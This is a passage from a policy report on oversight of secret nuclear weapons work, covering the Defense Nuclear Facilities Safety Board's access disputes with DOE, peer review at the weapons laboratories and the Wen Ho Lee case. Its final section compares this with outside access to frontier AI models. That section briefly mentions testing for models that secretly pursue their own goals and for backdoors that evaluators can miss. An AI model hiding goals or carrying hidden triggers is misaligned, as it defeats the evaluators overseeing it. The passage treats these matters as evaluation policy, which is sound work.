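Little of this involved warhead design secrets, but the waste drums and drains were behind the same fence as the pits. DOE had also argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from hazardous-waste law, until a federal court rejected the argument in 1984. The FBI could enter by force with a warrant, but it first needed evidence of a crime, and a raid comes too late to prevent the harm under investigation.

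### How the Safety Board works

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, eight months before the raid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has reviewed the Board several times. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reactor accidents had eroded public trust, and that lawmakers doubted DOE could keep its weapons plants safe without outside scrutiny. DOE's own account, Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), similarly cites growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

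Congress left the Secretary of Energy in charge of both running and regulating the nuclear weapons plants, and made the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board an adviser. One of the Board's first recommendations, in 1990, dealt with plutonium in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats.

The Board has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and no more than three members may belong to one party. Roughly 70 of its about 110 staff do technical work, covering about 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites watch daily operations and write weekly reports, while other engineers report monthly on the rest.

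The Board's engineers spend much of their time questioning assumptions in documents that the Department of Energy (DOE) has already approved. At Los Alamos, the Board found that the rules for moving radioactive material around the site did not account for some plausible accidents, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. Designers of a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before they received any radiation. The Board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption. An overseer with full access to these documents but no engineers could have missed both problems.

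The Safety Board's right of access is much stronger than the IAEA's, which covers only the minimum information its inspectors need. By law, the Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse access only to an individual who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties.

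The Board has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves. But it has a right to the weapons information it needs for its other work, for example at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

### From a draft to the Secretary's answer

The Board can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and evidence, but it can't fine DOE or order it to stop work. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the law puts through several steps:

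1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final version to the Secretary and publishes it for public comment.
3. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The Board can allow up to 45 more.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation, and the Secretary then makes a final decision.
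5. The Secretary writes a plan for carrying out whatever DOE has accepted, and has to tell Congress if the work will take more than a year.

If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) shows how long DOE can take to respond to the Board. The Board was concerned that DOE's nuclear facilities were ageing and that the department planned to keep using many of them. It wanted stronger safety requirements, including changes to Part 830, DOE's main nuclear safety regulation. The recommendation appeared in the government's official journal on 13 March 2020, and DOE replied 90 days later, on 11 June, the last day the law allowed.

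The Board then revised its recommendation. In its next reply, DOE agreed to address the Board's technical concerns but said it "cannot commit to a specific outcome in a future rulemaking". This caution has a legal basis, since an agency must consider public comments before it changes a regulation, but it also allowed DOE to accept the Board's concerns without promising to change the rule. DOE wrote an implementation plan, but the Board told Congress in January 2026 that parts of it were overdue, and they were still overdue in July.

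By then DOE had approved permanent exemptions from some Part 830 requirements for two projects at Pantex. The Board asked for the technical reviews behind these decisions. DOE refused, saying the documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

The Secretary can also reject a recommendation outright, and did so with a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. In 2023 the Board instead required DOE to report annually on safety improvements there, but DOE missed the April 2026 deadline.

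Other recommendations have led to changes. In its *Public comment on nuclear safety boards access to information* (2018), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight gives examples including flammable-gas monitors at the Hanford site in Washington state and the removal of combustible materials at Savannah River.

### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Department of Energy (DOE) replaced its manual for dealing with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the stricter Order 140.1. Deputy Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette told a public hearing that the manual had blurred the line between DOE, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers. The Board replied that the order wrongly limited its access to information, people and facilities, and that DOE was using it to claim that workers inside the plants were outside the Board's oversight. In letters quoted in the Energy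 Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* (2018), the Board said the first hearing had revealed disagreements about what the law meant.

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) largely supported the Board. GAO found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not, and that it departed from long-standing practice on which Pantex meetings the Board's staff could attend. DOE said the order gave instructions only to its own personnel and didn't hinder cooperation. But DOE's personnel control access to documents and facilities, so an order to them can keep the Board from getting either.

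Congress amended the law in December 2019. The amendment confirmed that the Board's mission covers workers as well as the public, and narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access. It also clarified that the Board may see but not publish "deliberative" information, such as drafts and internal advice. DOE issued a revised order in June 2020.

GAO warned that DOE still had some power to refuse access and could interpret it too broadly, and recommended a written agreement between DOE and DNFSB. They signed one in February 2022, three years and nine months after the original order. Exchange Monitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB* reported that DOE would restrict access only in limited cases. That June they signed a more detailed agreement, the *Supplementary Agreement for MOU* (2022), but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

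### The Board in 2026

The dispute resumed on 10 March 2026, when two senior officials, one of them Sosson, told DOE's field offices not to give the Board draft standards or deliberative information. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and pass the request to headquarters and the department's lawyers.

The officials argued that the Board is an adviser, that some buildings at weapons sites aren't defence nuclear facilities, and that the department must keep advice to the president and the Secretary confidential. They were right that the Board's authority has limits, but the case for withholding drafts is much weaker because Congress had settled that point in 2019. In a letter to the Secretary on 29 April, DNFSB (2026) also objected that the memorandum let DOE decide what access the Board needs, which the law leaves to the Board.

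The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that it had been denied no information in the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). A year later, it listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). It also counted long-unanswered requests as denials. The Department of Energy had not replied to the Board's April letter.

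Some of the refusals concern the Nevada National Security Site, where scientists carry out subcritical experiments. These use explosives and plutonium but don't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that DOE had withheld senior officials' unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases. Without the schedules, the Board's staff can't plan visits to watch dangerous experiments.

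At Pantex, the Board wanted to review the electrical testers that workers use on warheads, because stray current in a nuclear explosive could be very dangerous. Its staff asked for 33 documents and met twice with DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme. In March, NNSA stopped cooperating while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction, so the Board could not do the review.

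The Board has also lost nearly all its members. It needs three for a quorum and has had fewer since January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. It had also lost its quorum in October 2023, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, and has not had a full set of members since before the Covid pandemic, according to its inspector general in DNFSB OIG (2025). Thomas Summers left in October 2025 at the end of a second term. That left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

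The 2019 law that strengthened the Board's access also contributed to the loss of its members, because in most cases it stopped them from staying on until a successor arrived. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reported in the summer of 2026 that President Trump had announced no nominees to the Board in his second term. The White House had nevertheless asked for $45 million to run the Board the following year, $3 million more than Congress had last provided.

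The Board's staff can still inspect plants and write reports. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from DOE, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. But The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations in January 2026, after a year without a quorum. DOE was required to answer these recommendations, though not to follow them. Some DOE officials have also argued that they needn't answer certain other requests while the Board lacks a quorum. The Board says the law gives them no such exemption.

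### Programmes that only a few members of Congress know about

The Board's work is partly public, which isn't possible for the most secret weapons programmes. Members of Congress aren't automatically on the approved list for a special access programme.

The Secretary of Defense must report on the Pentagon's special access programmes every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. A new programme normally can't start until the committees have had 30 days' notice. A similar law covers the NNSA's programmes. For an especially sensitive programme, the Secretary can waive the usual report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, which can be as few as eight of the 535 members of Congress.

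Those eight may have no expert to help them understand what they hear. Senator Jay Rockefeller described this problem in 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme that the White House had disclosed to only a few congressional leaders. Intelligence programmes like this one had different reporting rules, but the restrictions were much the same. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that, without being able to consult staff or lawyers, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He kept a sealed copy, and the public learned of the letter more than two years later, after newspapers had exposed the programme.

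Legislators who receive restricted briefings on a classified weapons programme can try to cut its budget, but they can't explain why to most of the colleagues whose votes they need. They also can't easily check whether a briefing left something out.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO has staff with security clearances who can examine classified programmes. It can demand an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, but this power is limited. In 2002, a judge dismissed GAO's suit against Vice President Cheney for records of an energy task force. GAO also can't sue over records of foreign intelligence activities that the president has designated as exempt.

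The Central Intelligence Agency has used its special position to keep auditors out. GAO told Congress in 2001 that it had stopped actively auditing the agency in the early 1960s because it could not get enough information. The agency maintained that the congressional intelligence committees already oversaw it. Those committees can see more than GAO usually can, but they have far fewer auditors.

Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine, and they report to both the department's head and Congress. To protect national security, the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing certain sensitive matters, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

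In December 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that officials had not adequately justified running Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defence, as a special access programme. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who had no clearance, had helped to expose the project in 1991 and asked for an investigation. The inspector general could examine the secret files, but started the audit only after this outside complaint.

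Inspectors general are also easier to remove than GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term and whom only Congress can dismiss. In January 2025 President Trump fired inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies, including those at Defense and Energy. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

In a letter of 20 November 2026, lawmakers asked the Energy Department's acting inspector general to review Project Velocity, through which the department had revised 46 of its internal directives and cancelled four (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The department says the changes hold contractors accountable for results instead of procedures. The lawmakers fear that the changes weaken nuclear safety and federal oversight, and want to know whether contractors helped to write them.

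### Does secrecy let the department control its overseers?

An effective overseer needs access to information, technical staff who can understand it, and some power to make the department act, but few overseers have all three.

| Overseer | Access to information | Technical staff | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Board | Whatever it considers necessary for its work, by law | About 70 people | Can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and DOE must answer its recommendations, but can't order changes |
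| Congressional committees | Regular reports on most secret programmes | Small cleared staffs | Budgets, subpoenas and new laws |
| Members told of a waived programme | Whatever the briefers tell them | Often none | Influence over budgets, but little freedom to explain why |
| GAO | Broad, except for some intelligence work | Many auditors and some technical specialists | Can sue for records, but can't order changes |
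| Inspectors general | Broad within their own department | Auditors and investigators | Can subpoena contractors' records, but can't order changes |

Critics of this system argue that DOE can use its control of secrets against anyone who examines it. It can say that a document falls outside an overseer's remit, and the overseer may be unable to disprove this without reading the document. For example, DOE says the material it redacted from the Nevada reports was unrelated to defence nuclear facilities, but the Board's staff cannot verify this.

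DOE also influences what overseers can publish. After 11 September 2001, the DNFSB stopped offering many technical documents to the public, including some that DOE had approved for release, until DOE could check them again (DNFSB, 2001). In the summer of 2026, the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information. Such a review may be justified on security grounds, since a report on a weak fire door could help a saboteur, but it also let DOE delay publication of reports about its own safety.

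Supporters of the system reply that a legal right of access and a duty to report publicly make this kind of control visible and give Congress a chance to reverse it. Order 140.1 is good evidence for their view. The Board could hold public hearings because the order was unclassified, GAO could compare it with the law, and Congress could close the gaps. An agency with no legal right of access would have had much weaker grounds to object.

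Oversight also depends heavily on Congress and the president. The Board can't enforce the law, and the 2019 amendment did not stop DOE from making similar arguments in 2026. Publishing the Board's complaints has drawn attention from journalists and members of Congress, but DOE had not responded to the July report several weeks later. Even publicity is unavailable for a waived programme, because nobody can hold a public hearing about a programme whose existence is secret.

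Not all of the Board's problems come from DOE. Assessments in 2018 found that conflict among its members hurt morale and made outsiders doubt whether the agency could do its job. GAO reported in 2025 that the Board had since carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management. The main one it can't carry out alone is to bring in new members, whom the president must nominate. If nobody joins before Lee's term ends in October 2027, the Board will have no members to exercise its legal right to unfettered access.

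## Expert review inside the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Safety Board can examine the buildings where people handle warheads, but it has no authority to judge whether a warhead would work. Scientists make that judgment, and most of them work for the weapons laboratories. Of all the access covered so far, theirs is the closest to ordinary research. Inspectors can count warheads without knowing how they work, but reviewers need the measurements, the computer models and the assumptions behind them to decide whether a 40-year-old warhead would still explode as intended.

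Until the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, a designer who had made a serious mistake could expect a test to expose it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls such a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'". Since 1992 the laboratories have had to depend much more on ordinary peer review.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

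Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear parts of warheads. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs most of the other parts, which it can still test. Each warhead in the stockpile has one design laboratory responsible for it. Under a process that began in 2008, the director of that laboratory asks the other one for an independent assessment:

1. The second laboratory sets up a team, which gets the data on the warhead.
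2. The team builds its own computer model of the warhead and runs it on its own codes.
3. It reports directly to the director who asked for the assessment.
4. The director compares the report with the views of the warhead's own design team, and uses both in an annual letter on the state of the stockpile.

The two laboratories use different codes and different methods for calculating how plutonium behaves under pressure, so an answer they both reach is less likely to be a quirk of one program. When their answers differ, they look for the reason. According to the National Academies, this is how they settled some long-standing differences over plutonium and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations.

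The U.S. Code calls for each laboratory to have "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review. Nothing has to be hidden from the reviewers, because a Livermore designer already knows how to build a warhead and holds the same clearance as colleagues at Los Alamos.

These assessments replaced a more thorough method. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams began re-examining the design, test history and every component of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The work took years, and the laboratories switched to smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome.

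### Red teams in the annual assessment

Since 2003 the law has also required each laboratory's director to set up a red team to find flaws in the annual assessment. The team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, the red team gives its findings to the director, who must summarise them in a report to the Secretary of Energy. The director must also say whether any problem can be resolved only by a nuclear test.

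The Secretary can add comments but must send the report to the president unchanged, and the president forwards it to Congress. This stops the department from softening bad news, but the director still can, since the director picks the red team and writes the summary of its findings. A director at Los Alamos National Laboratory has described hearing from both the red team and Livermore's reviewers in the same summer, which makes it harder to overlook a problem that both have raised.

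### Reviewers from outside the laboratories

The National Academies distinguish true peers, who could have done the work themselves, from outside experts who understand the science but may never have worked on a weapon. Most of JASON's members are outside experts in this sense. US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, also runs a yearly review by retired designers and military officers.

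| Reviewers | Who chooses them | What they see | Where they work | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other design laboratory | Its own managers | The full data on the warhead | At their own laboratory | Nothing about particular warheads |
| Red team | The director under review | The assessment and the evidence for it | At the laboratories | Nothing, because the report is classified |
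| JASON | JASON picks its members, and the government clears them | Classified briefings, mostly from the laboratories | Mainly at a summer study in California | Often a short unclassified version |
| National Academies committee | The Academies, from people with clearances | Classified briefings where needed | At meetings in the laboratories | In 2015, a full unclassified report |

Reviewers without weapons experience can find things that specialists miss. Sandia's internal reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety feature of a warhead's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, spotted it. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study ageing plutonium, and both design laboratories adopted it. These examples probably aren't typical, because the laboratories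 themselves supplied them to the National Academies.

### How long does a pit last?

JASON's best-known review of this kind concerned the plutonium pits in American warheads. Plutonium decays slowly, and each decay knocks atoms out of place and leaves behind an atom of helium. If enough damage built up, the weapon's first stage, the primary, might release too little energy to set off the second. The Rocky Flats plant had stopped making pits in 1989, so if pits had a short lifetime, the United States would have needed to build another factory soon.

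In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore concluded that most types of plutonium pit would last at least 85 years, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60. Congress had ordered an independent review by JASON, according to NNSA's announcement of the results, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability Soon* (2006).

JASON's members heard briefings from the laboratories between July 2004 and June 2006, while the work was still under way. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the unclassified version of their report, describe three kinds of evidence:

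- Records of old nuclear tests that used pits of different ages. Some of the critical measurements were accurate to within 1 to 3 per cent.
- Experiments on old plutonium, and on new plutonium spiked with plutonium-238. This isotope decays much faster, so it squeezes decades of damage into a few years.
- Simulations of how a primary would perform if the properties of its plutonium changed with age.

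The test records showed no sign that ageing would harm the stockpile within a century. There was also concern that radiation might open tiny voids in the plutonium and make it swell, as happens to metal in reactors. The laboratories' experiments found no such swelling in aged plutonium, and theory suggested that it might never happen.

To turn this evidence into a lifetime, the laboratories compared two quantities. The margin, M, is the amount by which a primary is expected to exceed the minimum performance it needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far that estimate might be wrong. A pit reaches the end of its life when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. If ageing takes a known amount S off the margin each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is:

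T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uncertainty is 4 and ageing reduces the margin by 0.05 a year. A primary with a margin of 10 would last 120 years, while one with a margin of 5 would last only 20. If a reviewer then found that the uncertainty was 4.5, the first lifetime would drop to 110 years, but the second would halve to 10. For a warhead with little margin, the calculated lifetime depends heavily on how the laboratory estimated its errors. A reviewer who saw only the final lifetimes could not check those estimates.

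JASON endorsed a longer lifetime than the laboratories had announced. It found that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" with respect to plutonium ageing. The laboratories had proposed remedies for the others or were already applying them. Hemley and colleagues concluded that ageing mattered less than managing the margins, which engineers can increase, for example by changing the gas that boosts the primary's explosion.

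JASON also had reservations. Plutonium seemed to get stronger with age, but the laboratories had measured this by deforming it slowly at room temperature, and an exploding warhead crushes its pit extremely fast. JASON could not say what the results meant for a weapon. The artificially aged samples had reached the equivalent of only about 65 years, so a claim about a century went beyond the oldest material anyone had studied. JASON asked for older samples. Most urgently, it asked for further peer review of the estimates for several types of warhead, and the laboratories had largely completed that review by the time the report came out.

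The full report is classified. The public version doesn't identify the warheads with shorter lifetimes or give their margins, so scientists without clearances could assess the general physics but not the lifetime of any actual warhead.

### What later reviews found

By 2012 Livermore had samples with the equivalent of 150 years of ageing and reported that they were holding up well. But the laboratories were also starting to see some effects of age.

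Congress later asked JASON for another study, which was too broad to finish in one summer. JASON instead wrote a short letter in November 2019, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate. JASON wrote that current assessments did not "indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". But it said that the laboratories had not given ageing studies enough priority over the previous decade, and that their computer codes might not be valid for old pits. It urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible".

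The letter is more cautious than the 2006 review but doesn't retract it. JASON urged speed partly because a factory takes so long to build that, even if all went well, some pits would be 80 years old before the government could replace them. The letter's detailed findings are in a classified appendix, so outsiders can't tell how much of the urgency came from new evidence about plutonium.

NNSA nevertheless used the letter to help justify its plans to make new pits, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026). One of the planned factories, at Savannah River, is provisionally priced at $25 billion. Congress commissioned a fuller study, which JASON finished in March 2026.

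NNSA first released the summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) on 15 July with the entire text blacked out, although the heading was still legible and included the word "Unclassified". The department cited an exemption in the freedom of information law that protects internal advice, much the same reason it had given for refusing to share drafts with the Safety Board. It released the summary's text on 7 August but still withholds the full report.

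In that text, JASON reported that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far don't cast doubt on the weapons' current performance. It expects the laboratories to produce new assessments for each weapon by 2030. It also warned that some statistical analyses of historical data were "difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous external review. The summary gives no new lifetime, so the public still has only the 2006 figure, which predates the first signs of ageing.

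JASON has both advised establishing pit production and found that pits are ageing slowly, so supporters and opponents of a new factory can each cite it. The two positions are compatible, because a country might want a factory as insurance even if its pits are ageing slowly. How much to spend on one, and how soon, depends partly on numbers that only people with security clearances can see.

### The National Academies' study of 2015

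Congress also asked the National Academies to assess the quality of the laboratories' reviews, and NNSA paid for the study. All the committee members held clearances, and they had various links with the laboratories. According to the National Academies, the committee sent its questions in advance but let each laboratory arrange the speakers, and senior managers from all three laboratories attended every site meeting. Staff with complaints may have found it hard to speak freely.

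The National Academies committee's main conclusion was that peer review at the laboratories was "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in roughly 800 reviews a year of weapons or weapons science, about half of them internal. The design laboratories estimated that around a quarter of their reviews included somebody from outside the weapons complex.

The committee also found weaknesses. For all but the major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do about the findings. Sandia had good guidance but was using fewer outside experts than the guidance recommended. A sound review could fail to change anything. In one case, reviewers noticed a part deteriorating but did not argue strongly enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair.

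The committee was much more worried about the state of design competition, in which two teams independently design a warhead to meet the same requirements. The laboratories had held no full competition for the nuclear part of a warhead since 1992. The committee expected that within a decade or so the laboratories would have nobody left who had both designed and tested a weapon. It recommended new competitions that went as far as building a prototype, which would never enter the stockpile. This would give designers practice and so keep each laboratory able to judge the other's work.

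In the 2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a "reliable replacement warhead", and each criticised the other's design in a large meeting in front of NNSA and Pentagon officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it caused lasting resentment and mistrust of NNSA. The National Academies thought the scientists should have had a chance to answer one another before officials saw the results. The annual assessments avoid this problem because only the director sees them and no funding depends on them. Because they are private, however, outsiders cannot check whether the director took the criticism seriously.

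### Wen Ho Lee and the missing tapes

Letting many scientists work with the full data also makes it easier for one of them to copy it. Wen Ho Lee, who held a Q clearance, worked on weapons codes in the most secure division at Los Alamos. In 1993 and 1994 he moved classified files to an unclassified part of the computer network by labelling them unclassified, then copied them onto portable tapes using a colleague's tape drive in another division. In 1997 he made one more tape directly from the secure system.

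The ten tapes held computer codes for simulating nuclear weapons, data from tests, and files describing the exact dimensions of American warheads. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh* puts the total at 806 megabytes, a little more than fits on one compact disc. The copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, according to the *Statement for the Record* that the attorney general and the FBI director gave to Congress (Reno and Freeh, 2000). The network logged each transfer, but investigators did not reconstruct the copying from those logs until 1999.

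The FBI had been investigating Lee since 1996 over a different matter, the suspected leak of information about the W88 warhead to China, after a Department of Energy inquiry identified him as a likely source. Reno and Freeh admitted that the FBI should have checked that conclusion for itself. The FBI never established that Lee had leaked anything about the W88. When the laboratory removed his access to the secure area in December 1998, nobody told the computer help desk, which reactivated his account, and he used it to delete files.

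In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. Thirty-nine of them came under the Atomic Energy Act, alleged intent to injure the United States, and carried a possible life sentence. The grand jury did not charge him with giving secrets to another country, and Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had "no direct evidence" that he had done so.

Lee spent 278 days in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, unlawfully keeping national defence information on a tape. The government dropped the other 58 counts, and he was freed the same day. According to the transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico (2000), Judge James Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and that 278 days was not an unjust sentence for it. But Parker also said that the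 government had misled him into keeping Lee in jail, and he apologised to Lee for the way it had held him.

Reno and Freeh said they had accepted the plea so that they could find out what had happened to seven missing tapes. They also feared that a trial would expose weapons secrets, and an FBI agent had been forced to correct false testimony. Lee's supporters alleged that investigators had singled him out because he was of Asian descent, which Reno and Freeh denied. Lee swore that he had never let anyone else have the tapes. The government could not prove otherwise, but without the tapes it could not be sure he was telling the truth.

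### Limits on foreign visitors

The laboratories also receive many foreign scientists, mostly for unclassified work. GAO's *DOE Security* (1996) counted nearly 6,000 foreign visitors a year to the three weapons laboratories in the mid-1990s, 55 per cent more than a decade earlier. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) found that two of the three laboratories auditors visited ran few background checks on people from sensitive countries, and that some visitors with suspected links to foreign intelligence got in without the laboratories knowing of those links.

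The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (1999) was more reassuring. It knew of no case of a foreign visitor spying at the laboratories, whereas employees with clearances had compromised secrets. But GAO had found few checks, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The Board's stronger argument was that most of the work didn't need such protection. Only 25 to 30 per cent of research at the weapons laboratories was classified, and visitors from sensitive countries could not enter the areas where classified research took place.

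Congress tightened the rules in October 1999. The law (*50 USC 2652*) barred citizens of sensitive countries from non-public areas of the three laboratories unless they had passed a background review. It also suspended their visits from 4 November until the heads of the FBI and CIA and the Department of Energy's counterintelligence chief certified that the visitor programmes were safe. The Secretary could make exceptions, and work with former Soviet states on securing nuclear weapons and material could continue. These restrictions would not have stopped Lee, because he was an American employee.

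The department added security measures of its own, especially after two hard drives with weapons data went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. A commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, studied the effects for more than a year. Hamre describes its findings in *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Scientists thought that security staff cared more about compliance than about protecting secrets, and security staff thought that scientists didn't take the threat seriously. The commission concluded that the department's policies risked harming its science and its security. It recommended protecting a few sensitive "islands" well instead of imposing the same rules everywhere.

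The commission based much of this on visits and interviews, and Hamre gives no figures for lost discoveries or staff who left. Foreign students actually rose from 16 to 19 per cent of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000, though most of the new rules came too late to affect that figure. The finding about trust is more convincing, because security depends on scientists reporting their own mistakes and their colleagues' odd behaviour.

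Congress has since returned to restrictions based on nationality. From April 2025, it barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless they are US permanent residents or get a waiver (Ambrose, 2024). A bill described in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) would add Cubans and cover every national laboratory, including those that do no classified work.

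### How independent are the reviewers?

Los Alamos and Livermore can examine each other's work in full because each already holds the secrets involved. The drawback is that the government keeps two complete sets of weapons designs, which gives a spy two possible targets. According to Reno and Freeh, before Lee made his tapes, the whole collection existed in only two places in the world, the secure computers at Los Alamos and at one other national laboratory. AI companies have also tested each other's models, but without handing over the weights.

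The two laboratories are less independent than their rivalry suggests. They rely on the same records of old tests, and NNSA funds both. The University of California ran both for most of their history. Staff move between them, and the government has encouraged them to share codes, which saves money but removes some of the differences that make their reviews useful. Both also stand to gain if a review concludes that the country needs more experiments or new pits.

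Shared assumptions can greatly weaken a second laboratory's review. Suppose two laboratories each miss one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one flaw in a hundred. But if half of each laboratory's misses come from a shared assumption, they will both miss at least one in twenty.

JASON and the National Academies are less likely to share those assumptions, but they depend on the laboratories for briefings and on the government for clearances and money. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract through which JASON did its work, and the group might have closed if NNSA had not stepped in. That left JASON relying on the agency whose laboratories it reviews. Congress can reduce this dependence by ordering studies itself, as it did for the pit reviews, but NNSA still decides how much of the results to release.

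## Applying these methods to AI model weights

Outside evaluators usually see much less of an AI model than JASON sees of a warhead. JASON's members get classified data on the weapon, while evaluators mostly query the model through an interface. The company decides which version they get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

### Who gets access now

Two government bodies do much of this testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and has focused on national security since 2025. Private evaluators include Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own, and METR,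 which measures how much substantial work a model can do.

Some of this access goes beyond asking questions. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, along with design details and known weaknesses. But Apollo and the UK institute had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used white-box access to test a closed model, though they relied on public information and companies may have allowed more than they announced.

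Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It doesn't specify how deep the access must be.

In the United States, AI developers still decide for themselves whether to allow outside inspection. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory independent audits. Two months later, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from leading developers, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For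 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "an outside set of eyes" but doesn't say where the evaluators would be based. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside the companies.

That arrangement would resemble the Safety Board's use of resident inspectors at nuclear weapons sites. The Board's disputes with the Department of Energy suggest the wording of the access clause would matter a great deal.

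### Two ways to grade access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" more precise by defining three access levels, each based on what evaluators can do to a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

| Access level | What evaluators can do | Standard in the EU Code it is meant to match |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions without safety training, read its written reasoning and switch off filters | "Best practice" |
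| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations, and train the model towards an objective they choose | "More innovative" |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, using existing safeguards. The match with the Code is their interpretation, and a regulator might read the Code differently.

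They also argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another. An evaluator who has the full training data but can't inspect the model's internals may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Extensive internal test results also don't help much if the evaluator has only a few days to read them.

Hurel and colleagues looked at the same problem from the security side. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Their matrix sets types of access against seven risks:

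- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it
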